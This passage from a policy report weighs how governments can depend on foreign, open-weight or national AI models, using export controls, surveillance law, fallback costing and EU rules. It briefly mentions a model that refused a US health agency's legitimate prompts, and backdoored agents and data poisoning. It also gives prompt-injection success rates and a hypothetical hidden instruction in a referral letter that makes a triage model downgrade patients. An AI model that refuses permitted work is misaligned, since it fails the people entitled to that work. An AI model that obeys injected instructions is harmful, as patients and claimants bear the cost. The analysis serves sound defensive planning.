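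The practical damage was probably small, because Fable had been available for only three days and few organisations could have come to rely on it. A ministry that had kept its older Claude model running would have lost almost nothing. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would have been far more serious.

### Whether access to a model is an export

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians.

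The main dispute is over whether people abroad receive an export when they send a prompt to a computer in the United States and get an answer, since the model's weights never leave the supplier's servers. The Commerce Department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

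The department could argue that access amounts to handing over the model, because users can distil it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. With enough effort, an engineer can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules.

Rozenshtein finds the government's position at least plausible. The rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might qualify. But the letter, which Bloomberg published the day after his article, restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

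Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, took 11 days to file a complaint, asking a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the order. The controls ended a week later. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented the company. Because no court settled the question, the Commerce Department could try the same method again, and a foreign government should not count on an American court to stop it in time.

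### The "kill switch" argument

European politicians, including political rivals, reacted similarly to the suspension. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". His rival Jordan Bardella called for support for the French developer Mistral. The British MP Al Carns complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, though the pilots can't have got far three days after its release. The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, The Decoder reports. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* treats the suspension as the moment when the long-feared American "kill switch" became real.

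Christakis thinks this misreads what happened. According to press reports, US officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, Americans included. They had no obvious law for quickly ordering a full withdrawal, so they used export controls, which apply only to foreigners. He attributes the focus on foreigners to this legal tool, not to an attempt to cut off Europe. He still criticises the choice, because it denied the model to a French engineer defending a power grid but did not restrict an American criminal.

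His explanation of the shutdown is persuasive, although it fits later events less well. If he is right, the chance of losing a model depends less on a country's relations with Washington than on how dangerous American officials think the model is. The most capable models would then be the most exposed, and a simple one that reads rent letters would be fairly safe. However, American organisations got Mythos back first, and *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Washington deciding in July which allies could use such models.

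Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls instead of having controls imposed on them (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Customers can lose a domestic supplier too. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Within days, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts over possible spying or sabotage.

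Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions, under different statutes. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government first argued that the company could access its models after the Pentagon installed them, but later backed away from this claim. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access and that it couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

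In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems.

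The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who decides how a model may be used. Any customer and supplier can disagree about this, and a foreign ministry might have the same fear about an American supplier as the Pentagon did. The Pentagon could break with Anthropic because, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company, it had many other suppliers. A small country with only one national developer would be in a much weaker position, even though that developer was domestic.

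### American and Chinese law

The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers of communication and remote computing services to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. It applies to providers under American jurisdiction, which can include a European company that does enough business in the United States. A company that runs a language model for the public would probably count as a remote computing provider, since the legal definition covers processing as well as storage.

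The Act is a tool for criminal investigations. To get the content of a message, investigators normally need a warrant, which a judge can issue only on probable cause that the message contains evidence of a crime. A provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand that conflicts with foreign law, but the Act's own procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom and Australia. The Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data, and it does not let the government switch off or alter a model.

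American intelligence agencies have powers outside the CLOUD Act, so its safeguards do not cover every demand the government can make for data. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress has to renew every few years, a court approves general surveillance procedures rather than each foreign target, and a customer may never learn of a demand.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much less specific. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request such help. The law requires the agencies to respect people's legal rights and allows complaints about abuse of power. However, it does not require a judge to approve a request or set out a procedure for a company to contest one in court.

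Lawyers disagree about what Article 7 adds. Chinese lawyers acting for Huawei argued in 2018 that Chinese law did not oblige it to install backdoors in its equipment. The American legal scholar Donald Clarke replied that the wording hardly mattered, because a Chinese company has no realistic way to refuse the state and no independent court to protect it. Clarke's argument is more convincing for a foreign buyer, who has to consider what a company could do under pressure. But it shows only that the Chinese state could compel a supplier, not how often it does.

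| | CLOUD Act | National Intelligence Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Communication and remote computing providers under US jurisdiction | All Chinese organisations and citizens |
| What they must provide | Specified customer data | Support and cooperation, without a fixed list |
| Approval by a judge | Normally needed for message content | Not required |
| Way to contest a demand | Through the courts | No court procedure in the law |
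| Data stored abroad | Explicitly covered | Not explicitly mentioned |

Neither law matters much if the supplier holds no data. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to study attempts to get past the safeguards. If the benefits ministry sent Fable 10,000 claimants' letters a day, Anthropic, an American company, would hold about 300,000 of them at any time. Keeping the data is a good security measure for Anthropic, but it gives a foreign court or agency more to demand. The ministry could reduce the risk by removing names and account numbers before sending the letters.

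The public evidence for this second risk is mainly the laws themselves. Both governments have legal ways to demand data from suppliers, but the laws do not show whether either has used those powers on government data held by an AI company. Gag orders and official secrecy could hide such cases, so a lack of reports is only slightly reassuring.

### Slanted behaviour and faults only the supplier can repair

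In tests, some Chinese models have repeated Communist Party narratives and written less secure code for certain customers. The political slant probably stems from China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". It is possible but unproven that a state deliberately caused the insecure code or planted backdoors in widely used commercial models.

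Governments elsewhere also try to influence models. A 2025 American executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that met its principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A developer might train a model to meet these principles and sell the same model abroad. A ministry should therefore test an American model for slant too, particularly on questions where its own country's interests differ from America's.

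Customers often have problems with a model that they cannot fix themselves, though these are usually undramatic. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The CDC had to rely on Anthropic and its partners to resolve this. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the agency thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the solution, so this case was handled well. A customer with a less helpful supplier, or one whose government had fallen out with the supplier's, might have waited much longer.

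Fable came back slightly changed, with a new filter that Anthropic trained to satisfy the Commerce Department. The filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A foreign customer who had tested Fable on 11 June would have needed to repeat some of those tests in July, and could not inspect the filter or turn it off.

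### What local hosting changes

Governments often respond to these risks by requiring local hosting, but the term covers two very different arrangements. A foreign company may run the model in a data centre inside the country, or a ministry may hold the weights and run the model itself.

| Risk | Foreign company runs it locally | Ministry runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Remains | The copy keeps working, but updates and replacement chips may stop |
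| Foreign legal power over data | Largely remains if the company can read the data | Largely removed if no data goes back to the supplier |
| Hidden or slanted behaviour | Remains | Remains, but testers can examine the weights |
| Inability to inspect or repair | Remains unless the contract gives access | Reduced if staff have the skills |

Who controls the machines matters more than where they are. In June 2025, a representative of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French permission, though he said this had never happened. German customers would still have been foreign persons under the June order even if Anthropic had been running Fable for them in Frankfurt.

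Encryption protects data that the supplier stores but does not process, as long as only the ministry holds the key. But a company that runs the model can usually read whatever the model processes, unless the company uses confidential computing.

If the ministry has its own copy of the weights, it is much better protected against withdrawal, because a foreign government cannot recall a file from a computer it doesn't control. If the supplier ended the licence, the ministry would have a legal problem, but the model would still run. Over time the copy would fall behind newer models, and the ministry would have to find and fix weaknesses without the supplier's help. It would also have to protect the weights from theft.

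A backdoor in a model works just as well when the model runs on a domestic server, but local hosting can limit the damage. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned tried to download a program from the attacker's address. A server without internet access would have blocked the download, though it would not stop a backdoored model from giving false summaries or writing insecure code.

### Whether mutual dependence restrains governments

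Some people think governments worry too much about being cut off from foreign AI, because a cutoff also harms the supplier's country. If the American government cut off its allies, it would cost American companies money and encourage their customers to look elsewhere. It might also lose cooperation it needs.

The June case partly supports this view. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and the ban ended in less than three weeks. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that leading voices called the decision an own goal that weakened collective cyber defence. It also cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable does, which gives customers an alternative that American export controls can't restrict. Cooperation between American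 and European cybersecurity specialists nevertheless remained strong.

The United States also needs things from its allies. In late June, while the controls were in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other materials for AI. That need gives Europe some leverage, but joining when it did suggests that Europe was reluctant to use it. Countries that supply nothing Washington needs have even less influence.

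Mutual dependence restrains a government only if the people making the decision consider what their country could lose. Kessler testified that the June letter went through no interagency review, because such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Officials responsible for relations with allies may therefore have had little chance to object. The prospect of losing customers did not prevent the withdrawal, but it probably helped shorten it.

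Withdrawals of this kind have been rare, but governments have relied on large language models for too short a time to estimate how rare. If there was one such withdrawal in the three years from 2024 to 2026, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly chance runs from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent. Even that calculation assumes the risk is the same every year, and a change of government could easily alter it.

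A ministry can estimate its possible losses more reliably. Suppose caseworkers need five extra minutes per letter when the model that summarises 10,000 letters a day is unavailable. At €37.50 an hour, the extra work costs

10,000 × 5 ÷ 60 × 37.50 = €31,250 a day.

The June controls lasted 12 working days, which would have cost the ministry €375,000 if it had no other model. A withdrawal of 125 working days, or about six months, would cost €3.9 million. If each had a 5 per cent chance in a given year, the average yearly losses would be about €19,000 and €195,000. Those losses could justify keeping a second model ready, but they are far smaller than the cost of a national model.

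The calculation also assumes that the ministry could find the staff. The extra work comes to more than 830 hours a day, enough to occupy about 110 full-time caseworkers. Without them, letters would pile up and some claimants would miss rent payments.

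## Choosing between domestic, foreign and open-weight systems

A benefits ministry can train a small fraud classifier itself. It already has the past claims, and training the classifier on them takes minutes on an ordinary computer. But only a few organisations in the world can train good large language models, such as the one that processes claimants' letters, so the ministry has to decide whom to depend on for those.

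### Five ways to supply one service

The government could train a national model. It would choose the training data, hold the weights and decide when to release new versions, but it would almost certainly buy the chips abroad. The computing alone is expensive. South Korea is giving each of three competing teams the use of chips that would cost about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) to rent for six months, according to a Korean-language article by 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. No ministry could justify that expense just to read letters, so a national model makes sense only if many services share it.

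The ministry could instead download an open-weight model, adapt it to the country's forms and languages, and host it. Suppose it runs four servers at two sites, which cost €1.44 million and last four years, and employs eight engineers and security staff at €80,000 each. The yearly cost is

1,440,000 ÷ 4 + 8 × 80,000 = €1,000,000.

Calling a foreign company's model remotely is much cheaper at this scale. If the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300 for each of 10,000 letters a day, and the supplier charges €5 per million tokens read and €15 per million written, 250 working days cost

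(30 × 5 + 3 × 15) × 250 = €48,750.

Hosting is about twenty times as expensive, but nearly all of its cost is fixed. The two options would cost the same at about 205,000 letters a day, which is too many for one ministry but perhaps not for a whole government.

A fourth option is to run a foreign company's closed model in a data centre inside the country. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford study, describe three versions of this for cloud services:

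- The American company runs everything but adds controls, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services in court, which amounts to admitting that such an order could reach them.
- A local company runs the American company's technology. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, does this with Google's cloud. This gives the data more legal protection, but the local company still depends on the American one for new versions.
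- The system has no connection to the supplier's network. It can keep working through a withdrawal, so it appeals to armies and intelligence services, but someone has to bring in each update by hand.

Finally, the ministry could use more than one supplier, usually by keeping a second model ready as a backup. The backup should not share the weaknesses that could make the main model fail. For instance, two copies of the same open-weight model share any backdoor.

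| Option | Control | Capability | Cost | Ease of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National model | Highest, except over chips | Usually well behind the best | Tens of millions of dollars to billions | Hard, because the state has invested so much |
| Hosted open-weight model | High, but no say over the next version | Some months behind the best | €1 million a year in the example | Fairly easy |
| Foreign model in a local data centre | Depends on who has administrator access | Close to the best | More than the remote service | Hard if other software relies on the same cloud |
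| Foreign service called remotely | Lowest | The best on sale | €48,750 a year in the example | Easy, but the supplier can leave too |
| Combined suppliers | Depends on the second supplier | That of the main model | Both suppliers, plus a second set of tests | Easiest, since the replacement is ready |

The ministry can also leave a supplier more easily if it owns its test letters, its instructions to the model and the form that the model fills in. Changing models then requires little more than a new acceptance test. If the ministry has built the service on one company's special tools, it may have to rewrite much of the software. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that customers who use Nvidia's chips and software throughout would face this problem if they moved to another chipmaker.

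### How far open-weight models trail the best

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. By its latest figure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A government that refuses to use Chinese models may therefore have to accept a longer delay.

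Other measures are less favourable to open models. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private tests. The private test results are probably closer to what a ministry would experience.

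A lag of a few months matters little for a model that reads rent letters. Mozilla judges in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that either kind of model can do tasks that take a person less than about eight hours. The ministry's own replacement schedule may matter more. If it tests and replaces its model once a year, the model it uses is on average six months older than the newest one it could have chosen. The lag matters more for a team that defends a power grid against attackers who use the best models available.

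These figures all measure capability. A model three months behind in capability could be much further behind in resisting prompt injection, or not behind at all.

### Whether domestic means safer

A domestic supplier removes some threats. No foreign government can order it to withdraw the model or hand over letters. Domestic courts can make it produce its training records, and the state can vet the staff who handle the weights. But none of this makes the training data cleaner or the model harder to fool.

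A national developer would probably start with the same public web archives as other developers, including whatever attackers have planted there. Using less of the web would not help much by itself, because experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. An attacker who targets a small language may find the national model easier to poison than a large foreign one, because there are fewer accurate documents to contradict a false claim.

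Security staff are also scarce. In the public competition to hijack agents, 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against the strongest model and 8.5 per cent against the weakest. At those rates, if ten letters a day contained such an attack, or 2,500 a year, about 13 would succeed against the strongest model and about 210 against the weakest. A national laboratory with three security specialists could easily do worse. But the weakest model in the competition came from Google, which has many specialists, so the ministry should rely on test results rather than the supplier's size.

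A single national supplier can also become a single point of failure. Suppose ten public services each face a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing their model. If they use ten unrelated suppliers, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one service fails in a given year, but almost no chance that all ten fail together. If they share one supplier, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten fail at once. The average number of failures is the same, but a government can move staff to help one failed service and can't do that for ten. In September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon took more than 600 South Korean public systems offline, with no foreign government or AI model involved.

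Brookings also warns that governments may use sovereign AI as a tool of digital authoritarianism. A court or regulator independent of the ministry should therefore be able to inspect a national model too.

| Option | Poisoning | Evasion and prompt injection | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| National model | Much the same web data, but inspectors can see the records | Depends on the developer's security team | The state has to guard the weights and any personal data in them |
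| Hosted open-weight model | Training data usually unknown, but testers can scan the weights | Attackers can practise on their own copy | The original is public, but the adapted version may reveal personal data |
| Foreign model in a local data centre | Training data unknown and few checks possible | Depends on the developer, and updates may arrive late | The supplier's weights become a local target |
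| Foreign service called remotely | As above, and the model may change after testing | The supplier can spot attacks on many customers | No weights on site, but the supplier receives the letters |
| Combined suppliers | More models to check, though disagreements may expose a fault | An attack has to fool both only if both check each letter | More copies of the data to guard |

### What published weights change

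A ministry that holds a model's weights can keep using the model if the developer withdraws it, and can have testers search the weights for backdoors, but it seldom learns how the developer made the model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included full instructions for assembling the training data.

Attackers can download an open-weight model too. A gang that tests 10,000 altered letters on a remote service leaves a record of each one in the supplier's logs and may lose its account. With an open-weight model, it can test ten million on its own computer and send the ministry only the best one. The ministry's adapted version will differ a little from the public one, but the ministry should assume that the same attacks will work on it.

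The ministry can make up for some of this by keeping other parts of the system private, such as its filters and the thresholds at which a caseworker reviews a claim.

Open-weight models also take longer to repair. The supplier of a remote service can correct a weakness for every customer within hours, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version, which forty hospitals then have to test and install. On the other hand, nobody can change a hospital's model without the hospital's knowledge.

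For the letter reader, which can only fill in a form, holding the weights is probably worth the extra exposure. An attacker who practises offline might get it to enter a false rent, but a caseworker could still catch the error. The balance may differ for an automated border gate, where a single successful attack lets the wrong person into the country.

### When a fallback is worth its cost

Suppose an agency handles 100,000 cases a day with a foreign model that it calls remotely. It then loses the model for 18 days, as long as the American export controls of June 2026 lasted. Without a fallback, 1.8 million cases would pile up. If staff can handle 30 per cent of the normal load by hand, the backlog is

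18 × 100,000 × (1 − 0.30) = 1,260,000 cases.

If the agency has an open-weight model on its own servers that can handle 80 per cent, the backlog is

18 × 100,000 × (1 − 0.80) = 360,000 cases.

The difference persists after service from the foreign model resumes. If the agency can then process 120,000 cases a day while 100,000 new ones arrive, it clears 20,000 of the backlog daily. Clearing the whole backlog takes 63 days if the agency fell back on manual processing and 18 if it used the local model. If staff take cases in order of arrival, the longest wait is nearly 13 days after the manual fallback and less than four after the local model.

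However, the local model has to be installed and tested in advance. If the agency needs six days to do this, and does nothing by hand in the meantime, the backlog grows to 840,000.

To compare costs, suppose that each case in the backlog costs €10 in complaints, overtime and emergency payments. Keeping staff trained for manual work costs €200,000 a year. The local model costs €1 million a year, as in the hosting example, or €3 million if the cases need a larger one. If p is the yearly chance of an 18-day withdrawal, the average yearly costs in millions of euros are

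- 18p with no fallback,
- 0.2 + 12.6p with the manual fallback,
- 1 + 3.6p or 3 + 3.6p with the local model.

| Yearly chance | No fallback | Manual | Local model at €1 million | Local model at €3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €0.36 million | €0.45 million | €1.07 million | €3.07 million |
| 6% | €1.08 million | €0.96 million | €1.22 million | €3.22 million |
| 12% | €2.16 million | €1.71 million | €1.43 million | €3.43 million |
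| 40% | €7.20 million | €5.24 million | €2.44 million | €4.44 million |

At 2 per cent, the agency's best choice is to accept the risk. At 6 per cent, it should prepare for manual work. The cheaper local model becomes the best choice above about 9 per cent, and the more expensive one above about 31 per cent.

A single withdrawal in three years is compatible with every row of this table, so the agency cannot use it to choose a row. The agency should count every cause of a long outage, including bankruptcy, a cyberattack on the supplier and a contract dispute, which makes the lower rows more realistic. The cost of a late case matters just as much. If it is €100 instead of €10, the cheaper local model beats manual work once the yearly chance of a long outage exceeds 0.9 per cent.

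Agencies could share a local fallback model to reduce the cost, but they would save less than they might expect. If they all use the same foreign supplier and it becomes unavailable, they will all need the fallback at once, so it must have enough capacity for all of them.

### The EU's proposed law

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the suspension of the American models, the European Commission proposed a law to reduce this kind of dependence, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. The proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. Level 1 would require the provider to be established in the EU and to keep its equipment and the customer's data there, unless the public body asks otherwise. Level 2 would also require the provider's staff to be in the EU, and a foreign-controlled provider would have to show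 that it has prevented foreign access to the data and foreign disruption of the service. Level 3 would require staff to be EU citizens and would generally exclude foreign-controlled providers. Providers could declare their own compliance with level 1, but the higher levels would require an independent audit, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

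Each member state would assess which public activities help to preserve public order. Those activities would need level 2 or higher, and others would need level 1. WSGR Data Advisor lists tourism campaigns and general administration among the activities that could use level 1. A housing-benefit system might fall into either group. The text published by the Council of the European Union allows up to 12 months to move to a new provider. It also allows exceptions if no suitable service exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much.

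The levels apply to cloud services, so a ministry could run a poisoned model on a cloud that meets all the requirements. For AI systems, the proposal mainly adds a purchasing criterion called European added value, which must not decide the award. The proposal suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for this criterion, so a foreign bid 16 points ahead on the other criteria combined would still win.

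Critics object to the proposal for opposite reasons. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), co-written by Zuzanna Warso, predicts that it would preserve the status quo because about 70 per cent of public activities would stay at level 1, level 2 leaves room for the large American cloud companies, and the assessment ignores hardware. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) presents the objections of a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. Both could be partly right, since the Act could impose real costs on foreign companies at the higher levels while most ministries keep buying from them at the lower ones.

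Members of the European Parliament want the Cloud and AI Development Act to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still describes the act as a proposal, so there are no results to judge yet.

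### National models in South Korea, Switzerland and India

South Korea began its national model project in June 2025 with five teams and set a target of at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The government has since acknowledged that rapid progress elsewhere has changed the competition. It now wants the models to come closer to the open-weight ones in use worldwide, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

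The project has also shown that picking a winner is hard. In August, the start-up Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the three teams that advanced scored 37, 35 and 31. The government eliminated Motif anyway because benchmarks counted for only 40 of 100 points and it judged Motif's model less usable than the others. This weighting is reasonable for choosing a model for offices, but odd for a project with a performance target.

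A second Korean programme, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state money, will start in March 2027 and aim to develop the most advanced models. The government will spend 3.9 trillion won of this on 10,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). About 83 per cent of a budget meant to make the country less dependent will therefore go on chips designed by one American company. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the first project is still needed, because companies and public bodies would prefer a more capable Korean model if the second project produced one.

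A Swiss public consortium trained a model called Apertus on public supercomputers and published the weights, training data and training code. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and Apertus is not meant to compete with the strongest commercial models. But outsiders can search its training data for poisoned documents, which they cannot do with most open-weight models. Attackers can study the data too, although they would benefit only if they had planted documents in it before training.

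India's best-known candidate is the company Sarvam, which the government chose in April 2025 to build a national model. Meinhardt and colleagues say its main attraction is language. A voice assistant can process a caller's speech on Indian servers, under Indian law, with a model that understands the caller's dialect. Sarvam concentrates on models and applications and does not make chips, although it calls its platform "full-stack". It adapted one of its earlier models, Sarvam-M, from an open-weight model by the French company Mistral. A government that needs a service in a dozen Indian languages may find such an adaptation more useful than a weaker model trained from scratch.

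### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek in 2025, but most of the orders were narrower than the word "ban" suggests.

| Country | Start | What the order restricted | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January | Processing of Italian users' data by the companies behind the chatbot | Copies of the weights that people run themselves |
| Taiwan | January | Use by public bodies, including state schools, and critical infrastructure | Ordinary private use |
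| Australia | February | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on federal government systems and devices | Private devices |
| South Korea | February | New downloads of the app, until April | The website, and people who already had the app |
| Czech Republic | July | Use of DeepSeek's products in public administration | Ordinary private use |

These orders mainly address the danger that users' data will reach a Chinese company. They are sensible for that purpose, especially on government devices, and place little burden on citizens. A copy of the weights on a server without internet access sends nothing to China, so banning it needs a different reason, such as hidden behaviour or weak defences.

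A ban on model weights is much harder to enforce than a ban on an app, because a contractor can rename a downloaded model. Requiring suppliers to disclose which models they built on would be more useful, and it would also help with weak or poisoned models from countries whose models nobody thinks of banning.

### The argument over national capability

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2023 that every country needs to build its own "sovereign AI", but he has a commercial interest in that advice. Sales for this purpose reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. A better argument for national models is that hosted open-weight models are a good option only as long as someone keeps publishing them. If American and Chinese developers stopped, only countries with experienced teams could continue developing them,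 and teams gain that experience mostly by training large models themselves.

Brookings replies that almost no country can control every layer of AI, because a few places dominate minerals, chips, computing and other inputs. It recommends "managed interdependence", which means identifying which dependencies matter, spreading purchases among partners and ensuring that systems can move between suppliers. National projects can duplicate one another or leave expensive equipment underused. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among Brookings' donors and would benefit from this advice. Brookings says donations did not influence its findings, and South Korea's chip budget supports its main point in any case.

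Meinhardt and colleagues also favour interdependence but are more suspicious of products that companies sell as sovereign. They find that such products from large American companies often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A country may get its own data centre and still need one company's chips, software and updates. The companies can also change their plans, as OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate data-centre project in Britain. Buying from several companies helps less than it should because the strongest rivals are also American. They therefore recommend open-source AI as one way to keep more choices without giving up access to the best models.

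Both sides accept that a country will still depend on others for something. They disagree mainly about whether a domestic model is worth its price. A government that is unsure should first pay for people who can test, host and adapt models, because it needs them to run a fallback and would also need them for a national model. Training a national model before it has these people would be a poor use of the money.

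### Deciding use by use

A government can apply the same rule to each use of AI:

1. Decide whether the supplier may see the data. If not, and removing the sensitive parts would make the service useless, run the model on machines that the state controls.
2. Find out how long the service can manage without the model, given what staff can do by hand. If a loss of several weeks is tolerable and step 1 allows it, buy the cheapest service that passes the acceptance test, whatever its nationality.
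3. If such a loss is not tolerable, keep an open-weight model installed and tested. Use it as the main model if it meets the pass marks. Otherwise, keep it as the fallback behind a stronger one.
4. Train a new model only if no existing one can be adapted to do the job, and if enough people need it to justify the cost.

Under this rule, a public chatbot that answers questions about opening hours can use a foreign service. The ministry can also send claimants' letters to one if it removes the names first, but it should keep a local model ready because people's rent depends on the result. A hospital should run its triage model on its own machines and make sure radiologists can still read scans in order of arrival. A team that defends the power grid may need the strongest commercial model, with a weaker one of its own in reserve.

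The fourth step will rarely lead to a large national model, but it may justify a small one. For example, te reo Māori has almost no commercial market, according to Mozilla, so a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for it. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

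## Assigning duties through law, standards and procurement

Whichever model a hospital chooses, several organisations affect how well that model resists attack. The developer trains the model, the supplier builds it into a product, and the hospital, as operator, uses the product on real patients. One organisation can have several of these roles, and a ministry that trains its own fraud classifier has all three. The sector's regulator, the national cybersecurity agency and a body that tests models also have responsibilities.

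| Body | Main duties | Why this body |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Control the training data, protect the weights, test the model, announce new versions | It has the training records and can retrain the model |
| Supplier | Choose a suitable model, limit what it can do, test the whole product, pass on warnings | It designs the filters and permissions |
| Operator | Set pass marks, control who can send inputs, watch the results, keep a fallback | It sees the harm first |
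| Sector regulator | Decide which uses need approval, inspect operators | It knows what a mistake costs in medicine or banking |
| Cybersecurity agency | Collect reports, warn other users, help during serious attacks | It hears from every sector |
| Testing body | Attack models with current methods, share the results | It has specialists that few operators can afford |

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, and that principle is a good starting point for assigning security duties. Suppose a thorough test of a product's defences costs €60,000 and forty hospitals use the product. If every hospital runs its own test, the total is €2.4 million. If the supplier pays for one test and each hospital spends €5,000 checking its own installation, the total is €260,000. But the supplier wants the product to pass,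 so the testing body should choose the testers or run the test itself.

### How duties fall between a hospital and its suppliers

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads referral letters and suggests how urgently each patient needs to be seen. The supplier has 30 employees, and its software sends every letter to a language model run by a large foreign company. Someone hides an instruction in a local clinic's letter template, and the model starts marking all of that clinic's patients as routine.

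The hospital sees only the suggested rankings. The supplier could add a filter but can't retrain the model, and it may never look at the letters. The developer handles requests from thousands of customers, does not know that this one uses the model to rank patients, and may prohibit medical use in its terms of service. The medical regulator approved the product a year ago, when it contained an earlier version of the model. Nobody has told the cybersecurity agency, because nobody has broken into a network.

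Each of them has a reasonable excuse, and the contracts make the problem worse. The hospital has a contract with the supplier but none with the developer. The supplier, a firm of 30 people, had to accept the developer's standard terms unchanged. NIS2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services, has a similar limit. It requires operators to manage the risks from their *direct* suppliers, which would not include the developer here.

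The hospital should answer to the patient whatever caused the harm, because the patient deals with nobody else. But a hospital that is liable for faults it cannot see will either pay for other companies' mistakes or stop using the software. It therefore needs a right to obtain information from the supplier, and the supplier needs the same right against the developer.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

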